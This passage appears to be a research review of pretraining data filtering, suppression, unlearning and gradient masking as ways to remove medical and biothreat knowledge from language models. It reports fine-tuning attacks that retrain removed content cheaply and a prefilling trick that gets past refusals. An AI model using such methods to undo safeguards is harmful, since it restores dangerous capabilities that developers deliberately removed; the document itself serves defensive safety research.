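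The filtering methods differ much less on this test than on compute slowdown. Placeholder replacement's slowdown was more than 230 times that of document filtering, but it took only about nine times as many tokens to undo. The slowdown compares the filtered model with a tiny unfiltered one that is also bad at grammar, biology and everything else, whereas the filtered model has already learned these things when the attack begins. Part of the filtered model's high loss also comes from the very low probability it gives to flagged words, which a few examples can raise.

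Rathi and Radford also found that larger models relearned the removed content with a smaller share of their pretraining compute, whatever the removal method. The share fell fastest for RMU, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size.

### Training against the removed text

A developer who filters documents usually throws them away. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether using some of them as negative examples would make medicine harder to train back in. Their method, DETER, trains the model on document-filtered text in the ordinary way but adds a step of gradient ascent on removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Gradient ascent reverses normal training and changes the parameters so that the model gets worse at predicting the text. In simplified form, the two updates are

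$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

where *θ* is the model's parameters, *η* is the learning rate and *c* is the strength of the suppression. They set *c* to 5 for their three smaller models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

The optimiser adjusts each step using a running record of earlier gradients, and DETER keeps a separate record for each kind of update. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing one record raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.6, compared with 0.57 for separate records. It raised the medical loss by 11.0, compared with 0.47, but nearly all of the additional medical loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack, and the model was no harder to retrain.

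The experiment compared suppression with document filtering alone, placeholder replacement, and RMU applied to the document-filtered model. The attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the average number of fine-tuning tokens this took, in millions, over three runs of the attack.

| Model size | Document filtering | Placeholder replacement | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
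|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, training the content back in took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after document filtering, and slightly more than twice as many after replacement. The advantage of suppression grew with each increase in model size. Replacement also did best in the largest model, but that model had 20% of its tokens hidden instead of 15%, so size may not be the cause.

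All of these token counts are very small. The attacker used 40,960 tokens per step, so the largest document-filtered model recovered in two or three steps, the placeholder model in five or six, and the suppressed model in about 51. Document filtering with and without RMU afterward differed by roughly one step. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed for the suppressed model are only 0.010% of its pretraining tokens. If the suppression steps used batches as large as the ordinary ones, the developer trained against about 410 million medical tokens, and the attacker reversed the effect on PubMed loss with about 1/200 as many.

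Suppressing the content during pretraining made it much harder to recover than suppressing it afterward. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished, document-filtered model with 521 million parameters, using the same medical documents. Recovering the content then took 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when they spread the ascent through pretraining. They do not yet know what causes this difference inside the model.

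Suppression can also start later in pretraining. Delaying it until 60% of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps packed into the remaining time, meant that recovery at 521 million parameters took 16.0 times as many tokens as after filtering. This is consistent with the earlier finding that late loss masking works badly, because here the document filter had kept most medical text out from the start. The late start did more damage to biology than an early start did.

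Suppression also worked better on whole documents than on single tokens, at least in a small model. At 113 million parameters, recovery took 3.05 times as long after suppressing full documents as after filtering, and 2.4 to 2.9 times as long after suppressing only the tokens that a classifier marked as medical. The documents were the most medical ones in the corpus, and the classifier marked 73% of the tokens in similar documents, so there was little harmless text to protect. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that noise in the token labels may also have made token suppression less effective. They have not yet tried adding suppression to a model trained with placeholders.

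### What the extra resistance costs

These methods worsen the models' performance, as measured before the attack. The table shows how much higher the loss of the 1,030-million-parameter models was than that of the unfiltered model. The last three columns give the loss on correct answers to questions.

| Method | Ordinary web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
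| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Placeholder replacement | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Suppression damaged biology only slightly more than document filtering alone did. It made each token of a correct biology answer about 1.8 times less likely than in the unfiltered model, compared with 1.6 times for the filter. Medical answers became about 60 times less likely. Relative to its effect on medical answers, suppression damaged biology much less than replacement did, but it damaged answers to general questions at least as much as RMU did.

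Suppression raised the biology loss more in the smaller models. At 113 million parameters, it raised the loss by 1.01, more than replacement did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models may not separate medicine from neighbouring subjects clearly enough early in training, so suppressing medical text also disrupts features the model needs for biology.

### Matching PubMed is not the same as relearning medicine

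A model can get better at predicting PubMed articles without learning much medicine, because the articles share standard headings, dense citations and stock phrases about methods and statistics. The unfiltered model trained on educational web pages and got no extra training on PubMed, while the attacked model trained only on PubMed during the attack. The attacked model can therefore close part of its gap with the unfiltered model by learning the format.

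Glarou and Jaggi checked for this by measuring each model's loss on medical answers when its PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. The table shows the result at 521 million parameters, again as the increase over the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical answers before the attack | Medical answers when PubMed loss matched |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Placeholder replacement | +2.64 | +2.34 |
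| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model counted as recovered by the official measure, but its medical answers were slightly worse than before. It had started only 0.23 behind on PubMed loss, a gap it could close in three steps without learning to answer clinical questions. The RMU model lost nearly all the resistance that RMU had added on top of filtering.

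The attack also damaged the models' other knowledge. While the suppressed model caught up on PubMed, its extra loss on general questions rose from 0.28 to 0.71. An attacker who wants a useful assistant would have to repair this damage, perhaps by mixing in other text.

The results changed again when Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack, fine-tuning their two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. By the end, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but the placeholder models did about as badly as the suppressed ones. The suppressed models took about nine times as long as the placeholder models to reach a match on PubMed text, but a persistent attacker would have found both about equally hard to turn into medical models. This longer comparison used only one attack run per model, so it needs repeating.

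### Why the two papers' ratios differ

The two papers' results look inconsistent when placed side by side. All the numbers below are relative to document filtering in the same paper.

| Method | Rathi and Radford, 1.8B | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Loss masking | 2 | Not tested |
| Placeholder replacement | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Suppression | Not tested | 20.4 |

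The RMU rows describe different defences. Rathi and Radford applied unlearning to a model trained on all the medical text, and this defence was weaker than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi added RMU to a model trained on filtered data, so their combined defence could hardly be weaker than the filter alone. Their figure therefore does not show that unlearning is more durable than filtering. For the same reason, the 13-fold advantage of replacement over RMU in one paper does not conflict with the 1.5-fold advantage in the other.

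The gap between replacement and document filtering is harder to explain. The larger model may account for some of it. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter also strongly favoured recall, while Rathi and Radford's weighted precision and recall equally, which probably let more medical text through and made their document-filtered model easier to retrain. The hiding rates do not explain the difference, because Glarou and Jaggi hid tokens aggressively, which should have helped replacement.

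The teams also matched their methods differently. Glarou and Jaggi chose their hiding rate so that replacement and suppression would do similar damage to ordinary text, and they tuned RMU separately for each model size. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings throughout. If Rathi and Radford measured recovery on their usual medical test text, with unrelated tokens removed, their models had to catch up on medical words specifically, while Glarou and Jaggi's models could catch up partly on ordinary prose.

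The choice of optimiser also affects how many tokens recovery takes. Glarou and Jaggi trained most of their models with Muon, a recent optimiser. When they used AdamW, the other study's optimiser, for both pretraining and the attack, the smallest document-filtered model took 0.27 million tokens to recover instead of 0.13 million.

Both studies found that replacing flagged tokens makes a model harder to retrain than dropping whole documents does, and that the effect of RMU wears off almost immediately. Neither found a method that stops a determined attacker. Every model Glarou and Jaggi attacked reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss in fewer than 100 steps.

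### Resistance to 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues report that their document-filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning on weapons-related biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is about 3,000 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed to recover.

The researchers attacked each model by training it twice on all 24,453 scientific papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, in steps of about 33,000 tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the parameters and twice training only a small set of added ones. Filtering resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards they tested, which were versions of circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

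Most of the difference from the medical studies probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. They scored the models on exam questions about specific facts, not on how well the models predicted more papers of the same kind. The medical results show that a model can match an unfiltered one at predicting a type of article while its answers to questions barely improve. Training on a paper about one virus may also not help a model answer a question about another, so the attacker has to cover the subject fact by fact.

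The number also describes how long the attack ran, while the medical studies report when the model caught up. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00002, while the fastest rate against Rathi and Radford's largest model was 25 times higher. Larger models often need lower rates, so the attack was not necessarily weak, but a better-tuned one might have succeeded sooner. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist.

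The subject and amount of training also differed. Weapons-related biology is narrower than medicine, and the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as the largest model in the DETER experiments. 300 million tokens is about 0.055% of pretraining, still a hundred times the share that recovered PubMed loss after document filtering.

Companies often fine-tune open models on their own harmless documents, which can accidentally remove a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues also tested for this by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not rise.

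### When the content is in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract at hand. The researchers asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt.

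The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still read a scientific passage and find the answer in it. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the abstract, because the method disrupts the processing of text on the subject, whatever its source. Combining the two defences therefore covered both weaknesses, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning when they also supplied the abstracts.

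How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a language model. That is reassuring if the danger lies in a single fact, but less so if the person needs help to understand the paper, combine it with others or fix a failed experiment.

The model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. A company that keeps its weights private could give only trusted scientists a version connected to a database of sensitive papers, without having to train a second model.

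Nobody has run the open-book test on token-filtered models. They may do worse on it than the document-filtered biology models, which were trained on a great deal of neighbouring science. A placeholder model has hardly ever seen the flagged words, and Rathi and Radford's model interpreted a "cold" as a low temperature. A placeholder model might copy an answer out of an abstract but explain it poorly. A loss-masked model should explain it better, because it has seen the words throughout training.

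### How long filtering lasts in protein models

Protein language models allow a test with much cleaner labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and such predictions could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family.

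The strictest filter removed every protein that a public database lists as viral, along with close relatives from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the entries. No text classifier comes close to this coverage. The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. The models' loss on other proteins changed by less than 0.01.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. The table gives the compute needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size on proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

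| Model size | Compute to recovery (10<sup>18</sup> operations) |
|---|---|
| 8M and 35M | Under 0.04 |
| 150M | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650M | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3B | 14–24 |

Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens. The largest took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The models recovered sooner on the proteins of most concern, those from viruses that infect humans. The 650-million-parameter model had caught up on these by the first check, after at most 0.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The filter was too thorough for leftover viral data to explain the fast recovery, so the models seem to have relearned the subject from general knowledge of proteins.

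Maiwald and colleagues say that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's result. Part of the disagreement comes from the amount of pretraining. All the protein models were trained on about 315 billion tokens, while the medical models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed for recovery after document filtering hardly changed between the smallest and largest models, but the number of pretraining tokens grew ninefold, so the share fell by about a factor of 11.

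The growth in the protein models is also less certain at the largest size. The 3-billion-parameter model uses about 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter model. After adjusting for this, the larger model needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens, so the increase in compute at that size could come entirely from the extra compute per token. The increase from 150 million to 650 million parameters is clearer, with the larger model needing more than twice as many tokens. Maiwald and colleagues attribute this increase to the larger gap that filtering opens in bigger models, which outweighs their faster learning. They trained each model only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

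Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the lost ability. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model given the same training still did much better. This differs from the result with Wikipedia text, probably because the measurements taught the skill that the test required. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on closely related work could therefore undo part of the filtering without using any of the removed data.

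### The price of an attack

Compute is not much of an obstacle in any of these studies. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, the attack on Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model would take less than a minute on one H100. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even a full run of the 10,000-step attack costs only about 50 dollars if the attacker already has the text. Attacking a much larger model would cost more, since each token takes more compute, but the attacker would also gain more.

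O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are harmless by design. Someone who wanted dangerous material would need expert help to choose it, and perhaps to write it. This barrier hardly exists for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public. It is similarly low for medicine. Papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set average about 6,200 tokens, and the largest suppressed model caught up on PubMed after the equivalent of about 335 such papers, while the document-filtered one needed 16.

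A developer can make it harder to train the content back in by withholding the removed text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But text that came from a public web crawl is still in the crawl, and an attacker with a reasonable classifier could find much of it again. Material from restricted sources is easier to protect, and Maiwald and colleagues see their results as an argument for controlling access to such data as well as to the models. Nobody has measured how a small, carefully chosen set of texts compares with a large, carelessly chosen one in these attacks, so it is hard to say how much a shortage of good data protects a model.

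## Teaching the filtered model to recognise and refuse the removed subject

A developer who removes a subject may still want the model to decline questions about it. A filtered model that answers anyway probably won't reveal dangerous knowledge, but it can mislead people, like the loss-masked model that gave bullying as a cause of botulism. The objection to filtering is that a model that never learned the subject may not be able to recognise questions about it, and so may not refuse them. Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 essay by Wu for the alternative of teaching the model the dangerous material first and then how to respond.

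### Evidence from toxic language

Most of the evidence for the objection comes from attempts to stop models writing insults and hate speech. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to score the toxicity of documents in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and made several versions of the dataset by removing documents that scored above different thresholds. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, then fine-tuned every model on the same sets of comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Any difference in how well the models recognised toxicity therefore came from pretraining.

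| Documents removed | Training data kept | Change in recognising toxic text | Change in writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made the models worse at recognising toxicity, but the loss was much smaller than the fall in toxic writing. Part of this loss may come from training on less text, since scores on unrelated questions also fell. Less text cannot explain the first row, where the filtered model recognised toxicity better than the unfiltered one.

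The drop in scores at the strictest threshold was also uneven. Scores fell by less than two points on two of the four test sets, but by 7 and 9 points on two rounds of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. Fine-tuning apparently made up for most of the effect of the missing pretraining data, except on hard cases.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic training text can make a model easier to control. They mainly used steering, which finds a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations away from it as the model writes. Steering causes side effects if that direction overlaps with others. They measure the overlap, or "entanglement", of feature *i* as

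$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

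They then trained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25% of the total. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. More of its attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier words) also reached high accuracy, which helps because steering acts only on the 30 best heads.

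The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. The model with 10% 4chan text did best.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
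| DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. The size of the benefit varied a lot. With supervised fine-tuning, the treatment most like ordinary refusal training, including the toxic data improved the score by less than two points. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity score but seriously reduced general ability, raising the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.65 under weak steering.

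These results support the objection for toxicity, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve a model's recognition of toxic ones. *Alignment Pretraining* extends the argument to text about AI systems that deceive or harm people. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI improved the models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI did. The paper suggests this is because a model trained only on filtered text has hardly encountered AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it knows little about why some actions are harmful.

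### Refusal training after medical filtering

Rathi and Radford tested whether the same problem arises with medicine. They trained each of the probes described earlier on about 2 million labelled tokens. The probes could identify medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, except in the small token-filtered models, where they did noticeably worse.

They also trained the models to refuse, to see whether the models could act on that information. They fine-tuned the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to give a one-sentence refusal to consumer health questions from HealthSearchQA and a normal answer to ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then tested the models on new prompts of both kinds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

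In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The table compares each filtered model with the unfiltered one.

| Model | Refusing health questions, in a sentence | Refusing ordinary instructions, in a sentence | Refusing health questions, with one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder replacement | About twice as often | No notable increase | Much more often |
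| Loss masking | Slightly less often | Hardly ever | About as often |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than it refused ordinary instructions | Nearly as often as health questions | Slightly less often |

The placeholder model did best in both versions, so removing medicine did not stop it from learning to refuse medical questions. The document-filtered model's result depended more on the form of the refusal. It failed to learn which questions to refuse when it had to write a sentence, but it rarely refused ordinary instructions when it refused with a single token. Its failure with full sentences may therefore have as much to do with how it learned to write refusals as with whether it could recognise medicine.

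The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. If the placeholder model refused twice as often, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even though it had just been trained to refuse such questions. Longer refusal training might have raised that rate and narrowed the gap. Rathi and Radford used the same training settings for every model, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how well each model could do with settings chosen for it.

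### Telling trained words from untrained ones

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models can refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, by detecting words that rarely appeared in their training data.

A simplified example shows how this could make refusals spread from one disease to another. Suppose a model represents each question with three numbers that measure how unfamiliar it is, how much it concerns nerves and how much it concerns germs. The values are invented.

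| Question about | Unfiltered model | Placeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |
| Malaria | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
| Bicycles | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If a simple linear layer decides whether to refuse, one training step on the migraine question raises the refusal score of every other question in proportion to the overlap between the two representations:

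$$\Delta s(x) \propto h(\text{migraine}) \cdot h(x)$$

Here *h* is the list of three numbers and *s* is the refusal score. For malaria, the overlap is 0.18 in the unfiltered model and 0.81 in the placeholder model. For bicycles it is zero in both. The placeholder model has learned to refuse almost any question with unfamiliar words, while the unfiltered model has mostly learned to refuse questions about nerves. (A real unfiltered model also represents medicine in general, so its refusals would spread further than this.)

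One drawback is that the placeholder model should find it hard to tell migraine from malaria, because the two are eight times closer together in that model. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models do have trouble distinguishing branches of medicine. They used probes to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease, both taken from medRxiv, a site where researchers post medical papers. The document-filtered models did much better, and all the models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text.

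This fits the proposed mechanism but does not prove it. The researchers ran the neurology test only on models with 61 million parameters, and refusal training only on models 30 times larger. The gap in recognising medical text shrank as models got larger, so the gap between branches of medicine might shrink too. The test also shows only what information the small models lack, so it doesn't establish what information the large models use when they refuse.

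The mechanism also doesn't explain why document filtering did worse than no filtering. A model may be able to learn to refuse either from knowing the subject or from finding it unfamiliar. The document-filtered model may have known too little about medicine for the first, but read too many stray medical words in the documents the filter kept for the second. Another possible explanation for the placeholder model's success is that refusal training had less to replace than in the unfiltered model, which could already answer health questions well.

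Two fairly simple tests could help decide between these explanations. The first is to ask the placeholder model about harmless subjects with invented names, such as the rules of a fictional sport. If it refuses, it is probably reacting to unfamiliar words. The low refusal rate on Alpaca's instructions doesn't rule out this possibility, because they mostly concern common subjects. The second is to compare health questions that use technical terms with ones that use everyday words. If unfamiliar words cause the refusals, the model should refuse a question about diabetic retinopathy more often than one about dry lips.

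### Why toxicity is different

Toxic sentences often contain only common words. A model trained on data filtered for toxicity would still have seen every word in "People like you should go back where you came from", so it cannot recognise the insult by its vocabulary. It has to learn how the words combine and whom they target, and the filter removed the best examples of that. A question about retinopathy, by contrast, contains a word that rarely appears outside medicine. Rathi and Radford use this difference to reconcile their results with the toxicity research.

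The tasks also differ in that a moderation model has to judge each comment separately, including comments that only mention or quote an insult, whereas a model that refuses medical questions only has to decide whether a question is about medicine. Moderation is therefore closer to telling neurology from infectious disease, which token-filtered models struggle to do.

This suggests the objection should be weaker for subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, such as virology, and stronger for behaviour that people describe in everyday language, such as manipulation or fraud. The evidence comes from a few experiments with different models and measures, and no one has tested the comparison directly by filtering both kinds of content from the same model.

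### Where the line between refusing and answering can go

A developer who wants the model to refuse a whole subject can probably combine placeholder replacement with refusal training. It is harder to make the model refuse only some questions about a subject, for example to have it explain how to store insulin but refuse to say how much would be fatal. If the filter removed everything about insulin, the model has little basis for telling the two questions apart. It also could not usefully answer the permitted one, as the health-question scores showed.

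The developer could instead filter out only the forbidden material, but the model may then infer it from the permitted material. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, show this in an artificial world of invented facts about drugs and their effects. Users may always ask what a drug does, even if the effect is heart failure, because a patient might need to know, but they may not ask which drug causes heart failure. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world, then trained them to answer permitted questions and refuse forbidden ones.

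Every model learned to refuse forbidden questions when asked directly, including the models whose pretraining text left out the forbidden statements. But the models could still use the forbidden knowledge. The researchers wrote the first word of the answer and had the model continue, which got around the refusal 31% of the time on the model that had never read a forbidden statement. After further training on harmless data, the same model gave forbidden answers 43% of the time. It could do this because it had learned that drug B causes heart failure and could reverse the statement.

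Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%. This world is far simpler than real medicine, and reversing a fact takes much less reasoning than most dangerous tasks. Still, a developer filtering dual-use biology would face the same choice, because the material that lets a model tell a vaccine question from a weapons question may also help it answer the weapons question.

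A company that runs the model on its own servers can use separate systems for the finer decisions about what to refuse. The classifier that flagged the training text could screen users' questions for the subject, and a second model that knows the subject could decide which of those questions to allow. Like any screening, this works only while the weights stay private.

Refusals based on unfamiliar words might also be easy to avoid. Someone could describe a disease in everyday terms or explain the technical words in the prompt. Fine-tuning on medical text would make the words familiar, so it could weaken the refusals while restoring the knowledge. Rathi and Radford showed that a placeholder model can learn to refuse, but they tested refusals only on ordinary health questions, not against someone trying to get around them.

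## Methods that use the flagged text instead of discarding it

A filter removes only the text its classifier finds, and it leaves the developer without a model that has knowledge of the subject. Some methods instead train on the flagged text in a controlled way. DETER trains a model to get worse at predicting medical documents, and SLUNG includes toxic sentences in a model's input without training the model to generate them.

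Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted subject but stores the knowledge in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. Marking keeps the knowledge and trains the model to use it only after a special token. Whether either is better than filtering depends mainly on how many labels are missing and who will have access to the weights.

### Putting a subject in a removable part of the network

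In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which parts of a network each piece of text can change. The forward pass works as usual, but the training program replaces the output *a* of a chosen group of neurons with

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where *m* is a mask and sg leaves a value unchanged but stops gradients from passing back through it. Because *x* equals *a* for any *m*, the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. If *m* is 1, the text can change those neurons, and if *m* is 0, it can't.

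One method for removing a subject adds extra neurons to some layers and trains the model from scratch, steering the weight updates that flagged text produces into those neurons. It then deletes the extra neurons and repairs the damage with a little training on other text.

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When only some of the stories that mentioned them were labeled, routing removed more of the targeted content than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 of those stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

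In a larger test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome" and "influenza". Deleting the neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 on biology papers. After 32 repair steps on web text and a very weak attack that used only two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement only lowered the biology figure to 0.17, so the model had not just become less likely to write those words.

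### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the updates to individual parameters instead of the gradients at the neurons' outputs. Blocking a gradient at a neuron's output also stops it from reaching earlier layers, which disrupts their training. It also leaves some weights outside the removable part open to change by flagged text. Their method, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient normally and sets some of them to zero just before the optimiser acts:

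1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer as forget parameters. In the first test, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The rest are retain parameters.
2. On flagged text, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training changes only the forget parameters.
3. On text that is almost certainly harmless, the program switches the forget parameters off, so the model learns to work without them.
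4. On all other text, training proceeds normally and can change any parameter.
5. After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero.

Leaving out the optimiser's other adjustments, each training step with the forget parameters switched on is

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\text{forget}} L \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}} - \eta\,k\,\nabla_{\text{retain}} L$$

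where *η* is the learning rate and *k* is 0 for flagged text and 1 for unlabelled text.

### Removing Spanish when some labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of these stories, in English and in Spanish translation, and tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. To simulate a classifier that misses some of its targets, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

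Before measuring the loss, they adjusted each vocabulary token's score by a fixed amount, chosen using text in both languages. This limits how much extremely low probabilities for the removed words inflate the loss.

When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A model trained on data from a filter that missed the same 1% was noticeably better at Spanish. The masked model learned English more slowly, and by the end of training its English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through.

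The researchers also measured how much the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss}}{\text{Spanish tokens left unlabelled}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

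The leakage figures do not include the adjustment for very low probabilities, so they may make the removal look more thorough than it was. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology, because most Spanish words differ from English ones.

In further tests, the researchers varied the rates of missed and false labels. Masking had the largest advantage over filtering when the classifier caught 40 to 80% of the Spanish. The advantage disappeared when the classifier caught all of it.

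### Why missed text can still end up in the deleted part

Unlabelled Spanish can change any parameter, so the retain parameters could in principle learn as much from it as they would if the labelled text had been filtered out. Cloud and colleagues suggest that an effect they call absorption prevents this. Training on the labelled text builds features for the subject in the forget parameters, and the model then uses those features on unlabelled text about the same subject. Its predictions on that text are already fairly good, which leaves less error for the retain parameters to correct.

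A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the model needs one unit of some skill, of which the retain parameters supply *r* and the forget parameters *f*. The remaining error is 1 − *r* − *f*. Each labelled example raises *f* by a small share of the error, and each unlabelled example raises both *f* and *r* by that share. If a fraction *u* of the examples are unlabelled, *r* grows *u* times as fast as *f*, and learning stops when the two add up to 1:

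$$r = \frac{u}{1+u} \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+u}$$

With 20% of the examples unlabelled, *r* ends at 0.17, and deleting the forget parameters removes 83% of the skill. If the labelled examples are filtered out instead, the unlabelled ones train only *r*, and with enough of them *r* reaches 1. The toy model assumes that both sets of parameters learn equally fast. In the Spanish test, the retain part of each layer was about 30 times larger than the forget part and might have learned faster, so only experiments can show how strong absorption is.

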